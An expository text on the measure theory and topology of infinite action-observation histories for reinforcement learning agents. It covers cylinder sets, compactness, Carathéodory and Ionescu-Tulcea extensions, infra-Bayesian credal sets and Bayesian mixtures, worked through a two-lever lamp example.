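# Topological measure theory on spaces of infinite histories, for the theory of learning agents

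## Agents, infinite histories and beliefs about them

Topological measure theory studies how to assign sizes, such as probabilities, to sets of points in a space with a notion of nearness. In the theory of learning agents, the points are infinite histories. An agent, such as a robot or a program that plays Go, alternates forever between taking an action and receiving an observation, and an infinite history is the complete record of these actions and observations. The agent's beliefs are a probability distribution over infinite histories, or a set of such distributions.

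### The interaction

The agent has a finite, nonempty set A of possible actions and a finite, nonempty set O of possible observations. At each time step t = 0, 1, 2, …, it picks an action from A and then receives an observation from O. A finite history is a finite sequence of action-observation pairs, and (A×O)^* is the set of all finite histories, including the empty one. An infinite history is an infinite sequence of these pairs, or equivalently a point of (A×O)^ω. Gelb (2025) calls it a "destiny" in *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*.

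Suppose an agent faces a box with two levers, L and R, and one lamp. At each step, its action is to pull one lever, and its observation is 1 if the lamp lights and 0 if it stays dark. Each step has four possible action-observation pairs, so there are 4^n histories of length n, which is more than a million for n = 10.

A policy is a rule that gives a probability distribution over the next action after each finite history. An environment gives a distribution over the next observation after each finite history and action. Suppose that lever L lights the lamp with probability 0.5 and lever R with probability 0.9, whatever happened before, and that the policy chooses each lever with probability 0.5 at every step. The history "L, dark, R, lit" then has probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.1125. The probability of any finite history is likewise the product of the probabilities of its actions and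 observations, each given what came before it.

Much of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, assumes a Markov decision process, in which the next observation depends only on the latest observation and action. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, drops that restriction because an environment that contains another learner responds to everything that learner has seen. He still assumes that agent and environment are separate and interact only through actions and observations. This assumption fits chess, as Leike acknowledges, but often doesn't fit a real machine, which is part of the world it acts in.

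The agent also needs preferences. A utility function U assigns a number to each infinite history. For the lever box, let

U(h) = (1 − γ) · (o₀ + γo₁ + γ²o₂ + …), with γ = 0.9,

where oₜ is the observation at step t. Light at the first step is worth 0.1, at the second 0.09, and so on. A lamp that always lights gives utility 1, and one that lights with constant probability p gives expected utility p. The discount factor γ keeps the sum finite, and it also expresses impatience. Leike's effective horizon, the number of steps that hold all but a share ε of the total weight, is log_γ ε rounded up. Here that makes 22 steps for all but a tenth of the weight and 44 for all but a hundredth.

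### A prior over environments

An agent that knew its environment would only have to plan, but a learner starts with a class of hypotheses about its environment, and the classical Bayesian learner gives each a prior probability. Suppose the agent knows that L lights the lamp half the time, but thinks it equally likely that R lights it with probability 0.9 or 0.3. For this agent, the first pull of R has a 0.6 chance of lighting the lamp. If the lamp lights, the agent's probability for the 0.9 hypothesis rises to 0.75. If the lamp stays dark, that probability falls to 0.125, and the chance that the next pull of R lights the lamp falls to 0.375, below the 0.5 chance for L.

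The mixture of the two hypotheses is itself an environment, and it has memory even though neither component does. A prior and a policy together therefore yield a single distribution over histories. The prior of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, covers every computable environment and gives exponentially more weight to the simpler ones, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains.

### Why the horizon is infinite

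Gelb calls an endless horizon arguably the more realistic assumption for agents in the open world, as opposed to agents playing repeated games of Go, where the board resets. The assumption also has a mathematical justification that is at least as important, because claims that an agent learns are claims about limits. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, call a policy strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, its value converges to that of the best policy. Their weak version requires this only of the average value, so the agent may keep making serious errors at a vanishing fraction of steps. No finite history can settle whether a policy has either property.

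Discounting fits poorly with this, because what an agent learns late hardly counts. Valued from step 0, 99% of the utility of the agent at the lever box comes by step 44. Lattimore and Hutter avoid this problem by valuing the future afresh from each time t. Gelb lets γ tend to 1, and calls a class of environments learnable if some family of policies, one for each γ, has regret that tends to zero in every environment in the class. Regret is the shortfall against a policy that is optimal for the true environment.

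The choice of definition matters when mistakes are irreversible. In a modified version of the box, the first pull fixes the lamp's state for ever. In one environment L lights the lamp and R leaves it dark, and in the other the roles are reversed. A policy that pulls L first with probability p has regret 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second, so its regret is at least a half in one of them, whatever γ is. The pair is therefore not learnable by Gelb's definition. By Lattimore and Hutter's definition, an agent that has left the lamp dark counts as optimal afterwards, because it can no longer do better, and they acknowledge the same about what they call a "hell" state.

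Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, reject episodic benchmarks as well as the focus on optimal policies and expected sums of reward. Most of the theory described here keeps that focus.

### From counting to measuring

Elementary probability finds the chance of an event by adding up the chances of its individual outcomes. This fails for infinite histories. They are uncountable, because for any list of them, some history differs from the n-th entry at step n and so is not on the list. But for each k, at most k histories can have probability 1/k or more, so only countably many can have positive probability. Under the policy "always L", with its even chance of light, every infinite history has probability zero, so adding up their probabilities gives 0 instead of 1.

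The remedy is to assign probabilities to sets of histories. A *σ-algebra* is a collection of sets that contains the whole space, the complement of each member, and every countable union of members. If it contains "the lamp lights at step t" for every t, it also contains "the lamp lights infinitely often", because that event can be built from the others with countable unions and complements. A *measure* gives each member a nonnegative size, so that the size of a countable union of disjoint sets is the sum of their sizes. Under "always L", the lamp lights for the first time at step t with probability 1/2^(t+1). These probabilities sum to 1, so the lamp almost surely lights at some time. *Expectation* is the average of a function weighted by the measure. The expected utility of "always L" is 0.5.

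Policies and environments are functions of finite histories, while events are sets of infinite histories. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) connects the two using cylinder sets, each of which contains all infinite histories that begin with a given finite history.

A *metric* makes nearness precise by giving a distance between any two points. The distance is zero only between a point and itself, it is the same in both directions, and going through a third point never makes it shorter. For the lever box, two histories that first differ at step n are 0.9^n apart, so histories that agree on steps 0 to 9 and differ at step 10 are about 0.35 apart. A set is *open* if, for each point in it, it also contains every point near enough to that one. The set "the lamp lights at some time" is open because it contains, for each of its histories, every other history that agrees with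 it up to and including the first light. A set is *closed* if its complement is open, so "the lamp never lights" is closed.

A function is *continuous* if it takes nearly equal values at points that are near enough to each other. The utility U is continuous in a strong sense, since two histories that first differ at step n have utilities at most 0.9^n apart. This is because the steps from n onward have a total weight of at most 0.9^n. The function that is 1 when the lamp lights infinitely often and 0 otherwise is continuous nowhere, since every finite beginning can be continued so that the lamp lights infinitely often, and also so that it does not.

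A metric space is *compact* if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a point of the space. The histories "always L, dark for n steps, then lit forever" converge, as n grows, to the history in which the lamp never lights. The space of histories is compact because A and O are finite. A continuous function on a compact space reaches its maximum and minimum, so there is a best history and a worst one.

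### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Classical guarantees for Bayesian learners assume *realizability*: the true environment belongs to the hypothesis class. The prior has a "grain of truth" if it also gives that environment positive probability. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) restates the result that Bayesian predictions then converge to the truth, even when the future does not resemble the past. This convergence covers only what happens under the agent's own policy. For example, an agent that looks one step ahead switches permanently to L after one dark pull of R, and if R was the good lever, the agent never learns this.

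Without realizability, even the agent's predictions can fail. Suppose the lamp lights once, stays dark twice, lights four times, stays dark eight times, and so on, whichever lever the agent pulls. Suppose also that the agent considers only hypotheses on which the lamp lights with a constant probability, and starts with a uniform prior over that probability. At the end of every lit run, it predicts light with probability exactly 2/3, just before a dark run twice as long. At the end of every dark run, it predicts light with probability close to 1/3, so its predictions never converge.

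There are general reasons to expect misspecification, beyond the contrived example of the lamp. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that the physical world is far more computationally complex than any agent inside it, so a class containing an exact description of it would be intractably large. Other agents are another reason. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, consider a repeated game in which Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy lies in some class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may itself lie outside H. In that case, if Alice's strategy is in H, Bob's has to be outside it, so Alice faces an opponent she has ruled out. Similarly, AIXI considers all computable environments but is not itself computable, so no environment in its class contains a second AIXI.

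Theorists disagree about how far this problem has been solved. Leike presents a formal solution, a class of policies that contains all the computable ones and the Bayes-optimal responses to them. The construction relies on reflective oracles, idealized devices that answer questions about programs which may consult the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues build on it to get agents that can predict one another consistently. Kosoy and Pathak still call the problem open because they want a class that is both general and natural. Both descriptions seem fair. The constructions show that mutual prediction involves no contradiction, but they ignore limits on computation and so do not resolve Appel and Kosoy's complaint.

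### Sets of distributions and their worst member

Infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, drops the requirement that at least one hypothesis describe the world completely. Appel, writing as Diffractor in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, argues that an agent that cannot learn the true environment may still learn a property of it, such as "every other bit is a 0". The hypothesis is then the set of all distributions with that property. Suppose that L always lights the lamp at even-numbered steps and that nothing is known about the odd ones. "Always L" then guarantees a utility of 0.1/(1 − 0.81), about 0.53, even if an uncomputable process governs the odd steps.

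Kosoy and Pathak use *credal sets* as hypotheses. A credal set is a nonempty, convex set of distributions that is closed in the weak topology, in which distributions are near each other when they give continuous functions nearly equal expectations. Appel and Kosoy define the expectation of a function under such a set as the smallest expectation that any member gives it. Under the *maximin rule*, the agent chooses the policy whose worst-case expected utility is highest. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) describes an equivalent zero-sum game in which an adversary picks a distribution from the permitted set after each move. Diffractor calls this adversary Murphy.

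In the lever box example, let L light the lamp with probability 0.5 as before, and let R's probability be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9. R's probability may change at each step and depend on the past. Always pulling R guarantees only a 0.3 chance of lighting the lamp at each step, while always pulling L guarantees 0.5. No policy guarantees more than 0.5, because the set includes the environment that holds R at 0.3 throughout, so the maximin agent pulls L. A Bayesian whose prior gives R an average probability of 0.6 starts with R.

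This can seem too cautious, and if the credal set permits everything, every policy has worst-case utility zero, so the rule ranks them equally. But an infra-Bayesian agent also learns, using several credal sets as hypotheses. If one hypothesis is that R stays between 0.6 and 0.9, and this is true, the agent has to learn to earn about 0.6 or more on average. Appel and Kosoy show that an agent with low regret on every hypothesis earns on average at least roughly the best guarantee of any true hypothesis. Regret here means the shortfall from that guarantee, which is a lenient standard. If the wide interval is the only hypothesis and R always works at 0.9, an agent that always chooses L has no regret, even though choosing R would earn it 0.4 more in expected utility.

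Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working prototype of an infra-Bayesian agent. They report that it had lower worst-case regret than classical agents under Knightian uncertainty, where there are no grounds to choose a prior, but only in decision problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. The full theory also extends credal sets. Diffractor found no good way to update sets of environments, and so added to each measure a number that records the utility at stake in the branches an observation has ruled out.

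### Claims about agents and aids to proof

Many authors treat the measure theory as background. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) puts the probability space in a parenthesis and invites other readers to "take it on faith". This does no harm for much of the theory. In the *proof section to an introduction to reinforcement learning*, for example, Gelb uses the dominated convergence theorem, a standard result about limits of integrals, to prove that every environment has an optimal policy. For the lever box, one could instead use the fact that everything after step n is worth at most 0.9^n, and the agent would be the same.

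Assuming that the utility function is continuous, however, means assuming something about what the agent wants. Suppose the box gives a reward of n/(n+1) if the agent first pulls R at step n, and nothing if it never does. Waiting one step longer always gives a larger reward, but waiting forever gives none, so no optimal policy exists. The space of histories is unchanged and still compact, but the utility function is discontinuous at the histories in which R is never pulled. Optimal policies are also commonly undefined for events that depend only on the infinitely distant future, so *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) concentrates on events at finite times.

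It is harder to tell whether other assumptions express something about agents or only serve proofs. Leike calls the finiteness of actions and observations a technical requirement for the existence of optimal policies, but in the same passage defends it as natural, on the grounds that an agent takes in only a finite amount of information per step. One can test compactness, each notion of distance between beliefs, and signed measures in turn by removing the assumption and checking whether some agent loses its best policy or its guarantee, or whether only the proof has to change.

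## The space of infinite histories: cylinder sets, metric and compactness

Whether the space of histories is compact depends on which of its subsets are open. When A and O are finite, the standard topology on (A×O)^ω is defined using finite histories, which are all that an agent ever sees.

### Open sets from finite histories

For a finite history w, let C(w) be its cylinder set. At the lever box, for example, C(L, dark) contains every infinite history in which the agent first pulls L and the lamp stays dark at that step. A set of infinite histories is open if it is a finite or infinite union of cylinder sets. *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* (2015) calls this the Cantor topology.

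Taking the open sets to be the unions of cylinder sets gives a topology, because unions and finite intersections of open sets are again open. For unions this is immediate. For intersections, two finite histories either conflict at some step or one extends the other, so their cylinder sets are either disjoint or nested. The intersection of two unions of cylinder sets is therefore again a union of cylinder sets.

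This topology is more generally called the *product topology*, since (A×O)^ω is a product of infinitely many copies of A×O, one per step. Its basic open sets restrict finitely many steps and leave the rest free. "The lamp lights at step 3" is one of these, and many authors call it a cylinder set too. In the narrower usage here, it is a union of 128 cylinder sets, one for each history of length 4 that ends in light. If basic open sets could restrict every step, each single history would be an open set, and a sequence of histories could converge only if it were eventually constant.

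### The metric and the choice of γ

The metric from the lever box works for any γ between 0 and 1. Let d(h, h′) = γ^t, where t is the index of the first step at which h and h′ differ, and let d(h, h) = 0. Take a ball of radius δ ≤ 1 around h, and let n be the smallest integer with γ^n < δ. A history lies in the ball exactly when it agrees with h on the first n steps, so the ball is a cylinder set. Conversely, if w has length n ≥ 1, then C(w) is the ball of radius γ^(n−1) around any of its members. Every γ therefore gives the same open sets, and changing γ only changes the radius that corresponds to each cylinder set. For example, histories in a ball of radius 0.5 agree with its center on the first seven steps if γ = 0.9, and on the first two if γ = 0.5.

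The choice of γ does affect which functions are *Lipschitz*, meaning that their values never differ by more than a fixed multiple of the distance. The discounted utility U of the lever box is Lipschitz in the metric with γ = 0.9, but not in the metric with γ = 0.5. Suppose two histories agree before step n, and from then on the lamp is always lit in one and always dark in the other. Their utilities differ by 0.9^n, while the distance between the histories for γ = 0.5 is only 0.5^n. The ratio is 1.8^n, which is unbounded, although U is continuous in both metrics. Any distance between beliefs that relies on Lipschitz functions therefore also depends on γ.

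### Compactness by a diagonal argument

The space of infinite histories at the lever box is compact, because every sequence of histories has a convergent subsequence. There are only four possible action-observation pairs for the first step, so infinitely many members of the sequence begin with the same pair. We keep those members as a first list. Infinitely many of them share a second pair, and we keep those as a second list, continuing in the same way for every later step. The shared pairs form an infinite history h. We then pick one history from the first list, one from the second list that comes later in the original sequence, and so on. The k-th pick agrees with h on the first k steps and so lies within γ^k of it, which means that the picks form a subsequence converging to h.

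The argument works for any finite A and O. Tychonoff's theorem generalizes the result, stating that any product of compact spaces, even uncountably many, is compact in the product topology. The general theorem needs the axiom of choice, but we can avoid it here by always keeping the first pair, in some fixed order, that occurs infinitely often.

### What an observer can settle in finite time

A set S of infinite histories is open exactly when an observer of the interaction can confirm in finite time that the history lies in S, whenever it does. If S is open and contains the history, then some cylinder set C(w) inside S also contains it, so the observer knows the history lies in S once w has happened. Conversely, if every history in S has a finite beginning that guarantees membership, then S is a union of cylinder sets and hence open. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and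 O'Connor, 2026) proves this equivalence in the proof assistant Isabelle. Closed sets are the complements of open ones, so when the history lies outside a closed set, an observer can find this out in finite time.

In *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, Genin and Kelly (2017) reach the same result from the philosophy of science. They call a hypothesis verifiable if some method never errs and eventually settles on the hypothesis exactly when it is true. The verifiable hypotheses are the open sets. For example, someone watching an unknown program run can verify that it halts, but not that it runs forever.

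The set of histories in which the lamp lights at some time is open, but it is neither closed nor a cylinder set. It is open because it is the union, over t = 0, 1, 2, ..., of the cylinder sets in which the lamp first lights at step t. There are 2^(t+1) of these for each t, since the observations up to step t are fixed and the t + 1 pulls are free. The set is not closed because it contains the histories "always L, dark for n steps, then lit for ever" but not their limit, "always L, always dark". After a million dark steps, an observer still cannot rule out that the lamp will light. The set is not a cylinder set because it contains histories that begin with L and others that begin with R. Their only common beginning is the empty history, whose cylinder set is the whole space.

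If S is clopen, the observer learns after finitely many steps of any history whether it lies in S. By compactness, there is a single n such that the first n steps of every history determine this. Suppose there were no such n. Then for each n there would be a history gₙ in S and a history hₙ outside S that agree on the first n steps. Some subsequence of the gₙ converges to a history g, and the matching hₙ also converge to g, because gₙ and hₙ are at most γ^n apart. Since S and its complement are both closed, g lies in both, which is a contradiction. Every clopen set is therefore a finite union of cylinder sets.

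Computer scientists use both descriptions of clopen sets. Amjad and colleagues prove only that, for each history, membership in the set is determined at some finite time. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) require a single horizon for all histories. They treat the two conditions as equivalent, which is correct because each step has finitely many possibilities.

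The fixed horizon matters to their main result, which concerns objectives in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the lamp eventually lights". They call an objective learnable if some algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability, using a number of samples that depends only on the required accuracy and confidence and on the numbers of states and actions. The learnable objectives are exactly those with a fixed horizon. Their counterexample can be adapted to the lever box. Suppose each pull has a small probability p of working, and otherwise does nothing. When a pull works, one lever lights the lamp for good and the other breaks it for good. An agent that keeps pulling the right lever lights the lamp with probability 1. But if p is one in a million, 1,000 trial pulls have only a 0.1% chance of revealing which lever is which, and otherwise the agent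 has to guess. No number of trials fixed in advance is enough for every p.

Many sets are neither open nor closed. For example, no finite history confirms or refutes "the lamp lights infinitely often" or its complement, "the lamp lights only finitely often". Only the complement meets a weaker standard of Genin and Kelly, which lets a method err along the way as long as it settles on the hypothesis exactly when it is true. In a metric space, the hypotheses that meet this standard are the countable unions of closed sets. "Only finitely often" is the union over n of the closed sets "dark from step n onward", and a simple method for it is to believe it after every dark step and doubt it after every lit one.

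No method works for the claim that the lamp lights infinitely often. Given any method, we keep the lamp dark until the method withholds belief in the claim. It must eventually do so, since otherwise it would settle on a falsehood if the lamp stayed dark forever. We then light the lamp once and repeat the process. On the resulting history the lamp lights infinitely often, but the method also withholds belief infinitely often, so it never settles on believing the claim.

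The discussion so far concerns sets of histories. "R lights the lamp with probability 0.9" is a different kind of hypothesis, because every finite record of pulls and lights is compatible with it. Confirming such a hypothesis requires statistics and a topology on probability measures.

### Continuous functions and finite horizons

Because the space of histories is compact, a real-valued function f on it is continuous exactly when, for every ε > 0, there is an n and a function depending only on the first n steps that stays within ε of f on all histories.

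One direction doesn't need compactness. If f stays within ε of a function of the first n steps, then its values on any two histories that agree on those steps differ by at most 2ε. If such an n exists for every ε > 0, f is continuous.

For the other direction, let f be continuous. Suppose that for some ε > 0 and every n, there were two histories gₙ and hₙ that agree on the first n steps but have values of f more than ε apart. As before, a subsequence of the gₙ and the matching hₙ would converge to a common limit g. The values of f at both would then converge to f(g), so they could not stay more than ε apart. Hence for every ε > 0 there is an n such that any two histories that agree on the first n steps have values of f within ε of each other. We can therefore approximate f(h) to within ε by the value of f at the history that follows h for n steps and then repeats "L, dark" forever.

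Clopen sets are a special case of this. The indicator function of a clopen set is continuous and takes only the values 0 and 1, so any function of the first n steps that stays within 1/3 of the indicator determines its value.

We can approximate the discounted utility U by truncating its sum, as the *proof section to an introduction to reinforcement learning* does with discounted losses. Stopping after 44 steps keeps the error below 0.01. Adding half of the remaining weight to the truncated sum halves the worst-case error, so 38 steps are enough.

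Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, prove that every continuous objective is learnable from a number of samples fixed in advance, by reducing it to a problem with finitely many steps. The two levers that almost never do anything don't stop an agent with utility U from learning, because if p is one in a million, neither lever is likely to have any effect while the rewards still count. They also show that continuity is not necessary for learnability in this sense.

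### The space of policies

A deterministic policy picks one action after each finite history. There are countably many finite histories, so the set of deterministic policies is again a countable product of finite sets, with one copy of A per history. The diagonal argument, applied along a list of the finite histories, shows that this set is compact. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) instead uses a metric that depends on the first step at which two policies differ. Up to any given step there are only finitely many ways for a policy to act, so finitely many balls of any given radius cover the space. The space is also complete, so it is compact.

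*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) uses the same argument. Its count of policies is finite only if they are deterministic, although the proof writes their values as probability distributions over actions. The argument fails for randomized policies. For example, the policies that first pull L with probability 1/k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …, all differ at the first step, so any two are at distance 1. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2025) avoids this problem by using the product topology, in which policies converge if their distributions over actions converge after every history. The space is then compact, and the policies in the example converge to one that first pulls R.

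Many rules differ only in the actions they specify after histories they can never reach. For example, the rule "always L" must also specify an action after histories that begin with R. Two rules therefore count as the same policy if they agree on every history they can reach. For the first three pulls at the lever box, there are 21 histories of length 0, 1 or 2, so there are 2^21 rules, about two million. A policy needs only one action at the start, one for each of the two possible first observations, and one for each of the four possible pairs of observations, so there are 2^7 = 128 policies. The map from rules to policies is continuous, and continuous images of compact spaces are compact, so the space of policies is compact too.

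Some questions depend on unreachable histories. *Time Consistent Discounting* considers an agent whose discounting changes over time, so that it may later abandon its own plan. One response is to treat the agent at each time step as a separate player in a game and look for an equilibrium, meaning a policy from which no player would want to deviate after any history, reachable or not. If all rewards stop after step t, working backward from step t produces one. As t grows, some subsequence of these policies converges by compactness. If rewards in the far future count for little, the limit is an equilibrium of the original, endless game.

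### Countably many observations

If the lamp is replaced with a counter that can show any natural number, cylinder sets and the metric still make sense and the space is still Polish, but it is no longer compact. For each k, there is a history in which the agent always pulls L and the counter shows k at step 0 and 0 ever after. Any two of these histories are at distance 1, so no subsequence of them converges. A continuous function can now lack a maximum. For example, k/(k+1), where k is the first number shown, gets arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it.

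Clopen sets also need not have a fixed horizon. Let S be the set of histories in which the counter shows 0 at step k + 1, where k is again the first number. An observer always learns by step k + 1 whether the history lies in S, so S is clopen. But k has no upper bound, so no single horizon works for all histories. The indicator function of S is continuous, but for every n, any function of the first n steps differs from it by at least 1/2 on some history.

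With finitely many actions, the policies still form a countable product of finite sets, so the space of policies is still compact in the product topology. However, the metric based on the first difference no longer gives this topology. Let policy k pull R at step 1 if the counter first showed k, and pull L in all other cases. Any two of these policies differ at step 1, so they are γ apart. In the product topology they converge to "always L", because after any given history at most one of them pulls R. Their expected utilities in any one environment converge too, since the probability that the counter first shows k tends to zero as k grows. *Time Consistent Discounting* assumes that both actions and observations are finite to guarantee an optimal policy, but for a known environment with discounted, bounded rewards, finitely many actions are enough.

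## How a policy and an environment determine a probability measure

The probability of a finite history, the product of the probabilities of its actions and observations, is also the probability of its cylinder set. Let w be the history a₀o₀a₁o₁…aₙ₋₁oₙ₋₁, and let wₖ be its first k pairs. A policy π and an environment μ then give C(w) the probability

μ^π(C(w)) = π(a₀ | w₀) · μ(o₀ | w₀a₀) · … · π(aₙ₋₁ | wₙ₋₁) · μ(oₙ₋₁ | wₙ₋₁aₙ₋₁).

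At the original lever box, under the policy that picks each lever with probability 0.5, the four histories of length one have these probabilities:

| History | Policy's factor | Environment's factor | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, dark | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| L, lit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| R, dark | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| R, lit | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The probabilities sum to 1 and are consistent with those of longer histories. For example, the four ways to continue "L, lit" by one step have probabilities 0.0625, 0.0625, 0.0125 and 0.1125, which sum to 0.25, the probability of "L, lit" itself. This holds for every policy and environment, because the probabilities of the next action sum to 1, and so do those of the observation that follows it.

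### From cylinder sets to all events

To find the probability of a finite union of cylinder sets, we can split it into disjoint cylinder sets and add their probabilities. The total does not depend on how we split the union, because the probabilities are consistent. An event such as "the lamp lights infinitely often" is not a finite union of cylinder sets, so the product formula does not directly give its probability.

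Carathéodory's extension theorem assigns probabilities to the remaining events. *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (Marion, 2025) states the theorem and a lemma that simplifies its main condition. Suppose the probabilities of the Aₙ tend to zero whenever A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ … are finite unions of cylinder sets with no history common to all of them. Then the assignment extends to a measure on the smallest σ-algebra that contains the cylinder sets.

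Compactness guarantees this condition. Suppose that no Aₙ is empty, and pick a history hₙ from each. Some subsequence of the hₙ converges to a history h. Each Aₙ is closed and contains all but finitely many of the hₙ, so it contains h. So if the shrinking sets Aₙ have no history in common, some Aₙ is empty, and the probability is zero from then on. Hay (2007), in *Universal Semimeasures*, uses a combinatorial form of the same argument: if every infinite history begins with exactly one member of some set of finite histories, that set is finite.

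The extension is unique. Two cylinder sets are either nested or disjoint, so the cylinder sets together with the empty set are closed under intersection. The π-λ theorem then implies that if two probability measures agree on all cylinder sets, they agree on every event in the σ-algebra. We write μ^π for the measure that π and μ determine.

The argument fails if histories are missing from the space. Suppose a modeller leaves out every history in which the lamp never lights, and then considers an environment with a broken lamp. The product formula still gives consistent numbers, and the event "dark for the first n steps" has probability 1 for every n. But no remaining history belongs to all of these events, so no measure on the reduced space matches the numbers.

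### The theorems of Kolmogorov and Ionescu-Tulcea

If we replace the lamp with a counter that can show any natural number, the space of histories is not compact, but two more general theorems still apply.

Kolmogorov's extension theorem starts from a probability distribution over the first n steps for each n. These distributions must be consistent, meaning that marginalizing out the last step of the distribution over n + 1 steps gives the distribution over n steps. If the possible outcomes at each step form a standard Borel space, such as a finite set, the natural numbers or the real line, then exactly one probability measure on infinite sequences agrees with all these distributions.

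A *Markov kernel* assigns to each point of one space a probability distribution on another, so that the probability of any measurable set is a measurable function of the point. Suppose that for each n, a kernel gives the distribution of the next outcome after every sequence of n outcomes. By Ionescu-Tulcea's theorem, exactly one probability measure on infinite sequences agrees with these kernels at every step. The outcomes may come from any measurable spaces, with no topology required. Policies and environments are such kernels, used in turn, though with continuous observations one has to assume that they are measurable.

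Marion's proof builds a sequence one outcome at a time, much like the diagonal argument for compactness. Let A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ … be events that each depend on finitely many steps, and suppose that all have probability at least ε > 0. Then there is a first outcome x₁ given which every Aₙ has conditional probability at least ε. Otherwise the limit of these conditional probabilities would be below ε for every first outcome, and so would the average of that limit over first outcomes. The same reasoning gives a second outcome x₂, then a third, and so on. After the steps that determine Aₙ, its conditional probability is 0 or 1, so it must be 1 because it is at least ε. The sequence x₁, x₂, … therefore lies in every Aₙ.

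On arbitrary measurable spaces, consistent distributions on finite sequences may not extend to a measure on infinite sequences if they don't come from kernels. Using the axiom of choice, one can find sets X₁ ⊇ X₂ ⊇ … of numbers between 0 and 1 that have no number in common, although every measurable set containing any one of them has length 1. For each n, drawing a number uniformly from Xₙ and repeating it n times gives a distribution on sequences of length n. These distributions are consistent. But if a measure on infinite sequences with nth term in Xₙ agreed with them, then with probability 1 the sequence would be a single number repeated forever. That number would lie in every Xₙ, which is impossible because the sets have no number in common.

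This cannot happen to an agent, because its policy and environment supply the kernels. Compactness of the history space therefore makes μ^π easier to construct but is not necessary. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025), which describes part of the mathematical library of the proof assistant Lean, gives an application close to reinforcement learning. An algorithm searches for the minimum of a function by choosing points and receiving noisy values of the function at those points. The claim that its choices converge to a minimizer with probability 1 only makes sense on a probability space that contains the whole infinite run, and Ionescu-Tulcea's theorem provides one.

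### An environment is more than a measure

Suppose two environments differ only in that R lights the lamp with probability 0.9 in one and never lights it in the other. Under the policy "always L", both yield the same measure on histories. An agent that plans has to compare what would happen under different policies, so it needs more than one measure. An environment provides a function that sends each policy π to a measure μ^π. Whether this function is continuous depends on how one measures the distance between beliefs.

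The measure μ^π determines the environment's response to action a after history w only if the agent has a positive probability of reaching w and then taking a. If the policy gives both levers a positive probability after every history, μ^π therefore determines all of the environment's responses except those that follow observations with probability zero whatever the agent does.

Multiplying only the environment's factors gives μ(o₀…oₙ₋₁ ‖ a₀…aₙ₋₁), the probability of the observations if the agent takes these actions. For "L, dark, R, lit" it is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. These probabilities sum to 1 for each sequence of actions, so they sum to 2 over all histories of length one (third column of the table). *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* therefore warns in a footnote against reading an environment as a joint distribution over actions and percepts.

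A family of distributions over observations, one for each infinite sequence of actions, comes from an environment only if observations do not depend on later actions. Leike calls this condition *chronological*. It excludes a lamp that lights at step 0 if and only if the agent pulls R at step 1.

### Mixing environments

A prior that gives weight w(ν) to each environment ν in a countable class defines a mixture environment ξ:

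ξ(o₀…oₙ₋₁ ‖ a₀…aₙ₋₁) = Σ w(ν) · ν(o₀…oₙ₋₁ ‖ a₀…aₙ₋₁).

The sum weights whole products by the prior, and averaging the one-step probabilities before multiplying them would give a different answer. Suppose again that R lights the lamp with probability 0.9 or 0.3, and that the agent finds both equally likely. If it pulls R twice, the probability of "lit, then dark" is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.15. Averaging at each step would give 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, because it doesn't update the prior weights after the first pull.

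The mixture's prediction for the next step is the average of its components' predictions, weighted by their *posterior* weights. After a history with actions a and observations o, the posterior weight of ν is w(ν) · ν(o ‖ a) / ξ(o ‖ a). After "R, lit, R, dark", the hypothesis that R lights the lamp with probability 0.9 has weight 0.045/0.15 = 0.3, so the next pull of R has a 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48 chance of lighting the lamp. The policy does not appear in the formula, so an agent's choice of action is not evidence about its environment. The weights are defined even for histories that the policy never reaches, provided that ξ(o ‖ a) is not zero. When it is zero, separate updating rules are needed.

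Under ξ^π, the expected value of each posterior weight after the next step, given the history so far, equals its current value. For example, the first pull of R moves the weight of the hypothesis 0.9 from 0.5 to 0.75 with probability 0.6 or to 0.125 with probability 0.4, so its expected value is still 0.5. A sequence of random quantities with this property is called a *martingale*. Since the weights are never negative, the martingale convergence theorem implies that they converge with probability 1 under ξ^π.

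For a fixed policy, the expected utility in ξ is the weighted average of its expected utilities in the components. The best achievable utility in ξ is at most the weighted average of the best utilities in the components, as Leike proves for discounted rewards, because the agent must use the same policy in every component. An agent told in advance which lever is better would get 0.9 half the time and 0.5 otherwise, an average of 0.7. The policy "always R" gets 0.6 without this information, and the best learning policy gets between 0.6 and 0.7.

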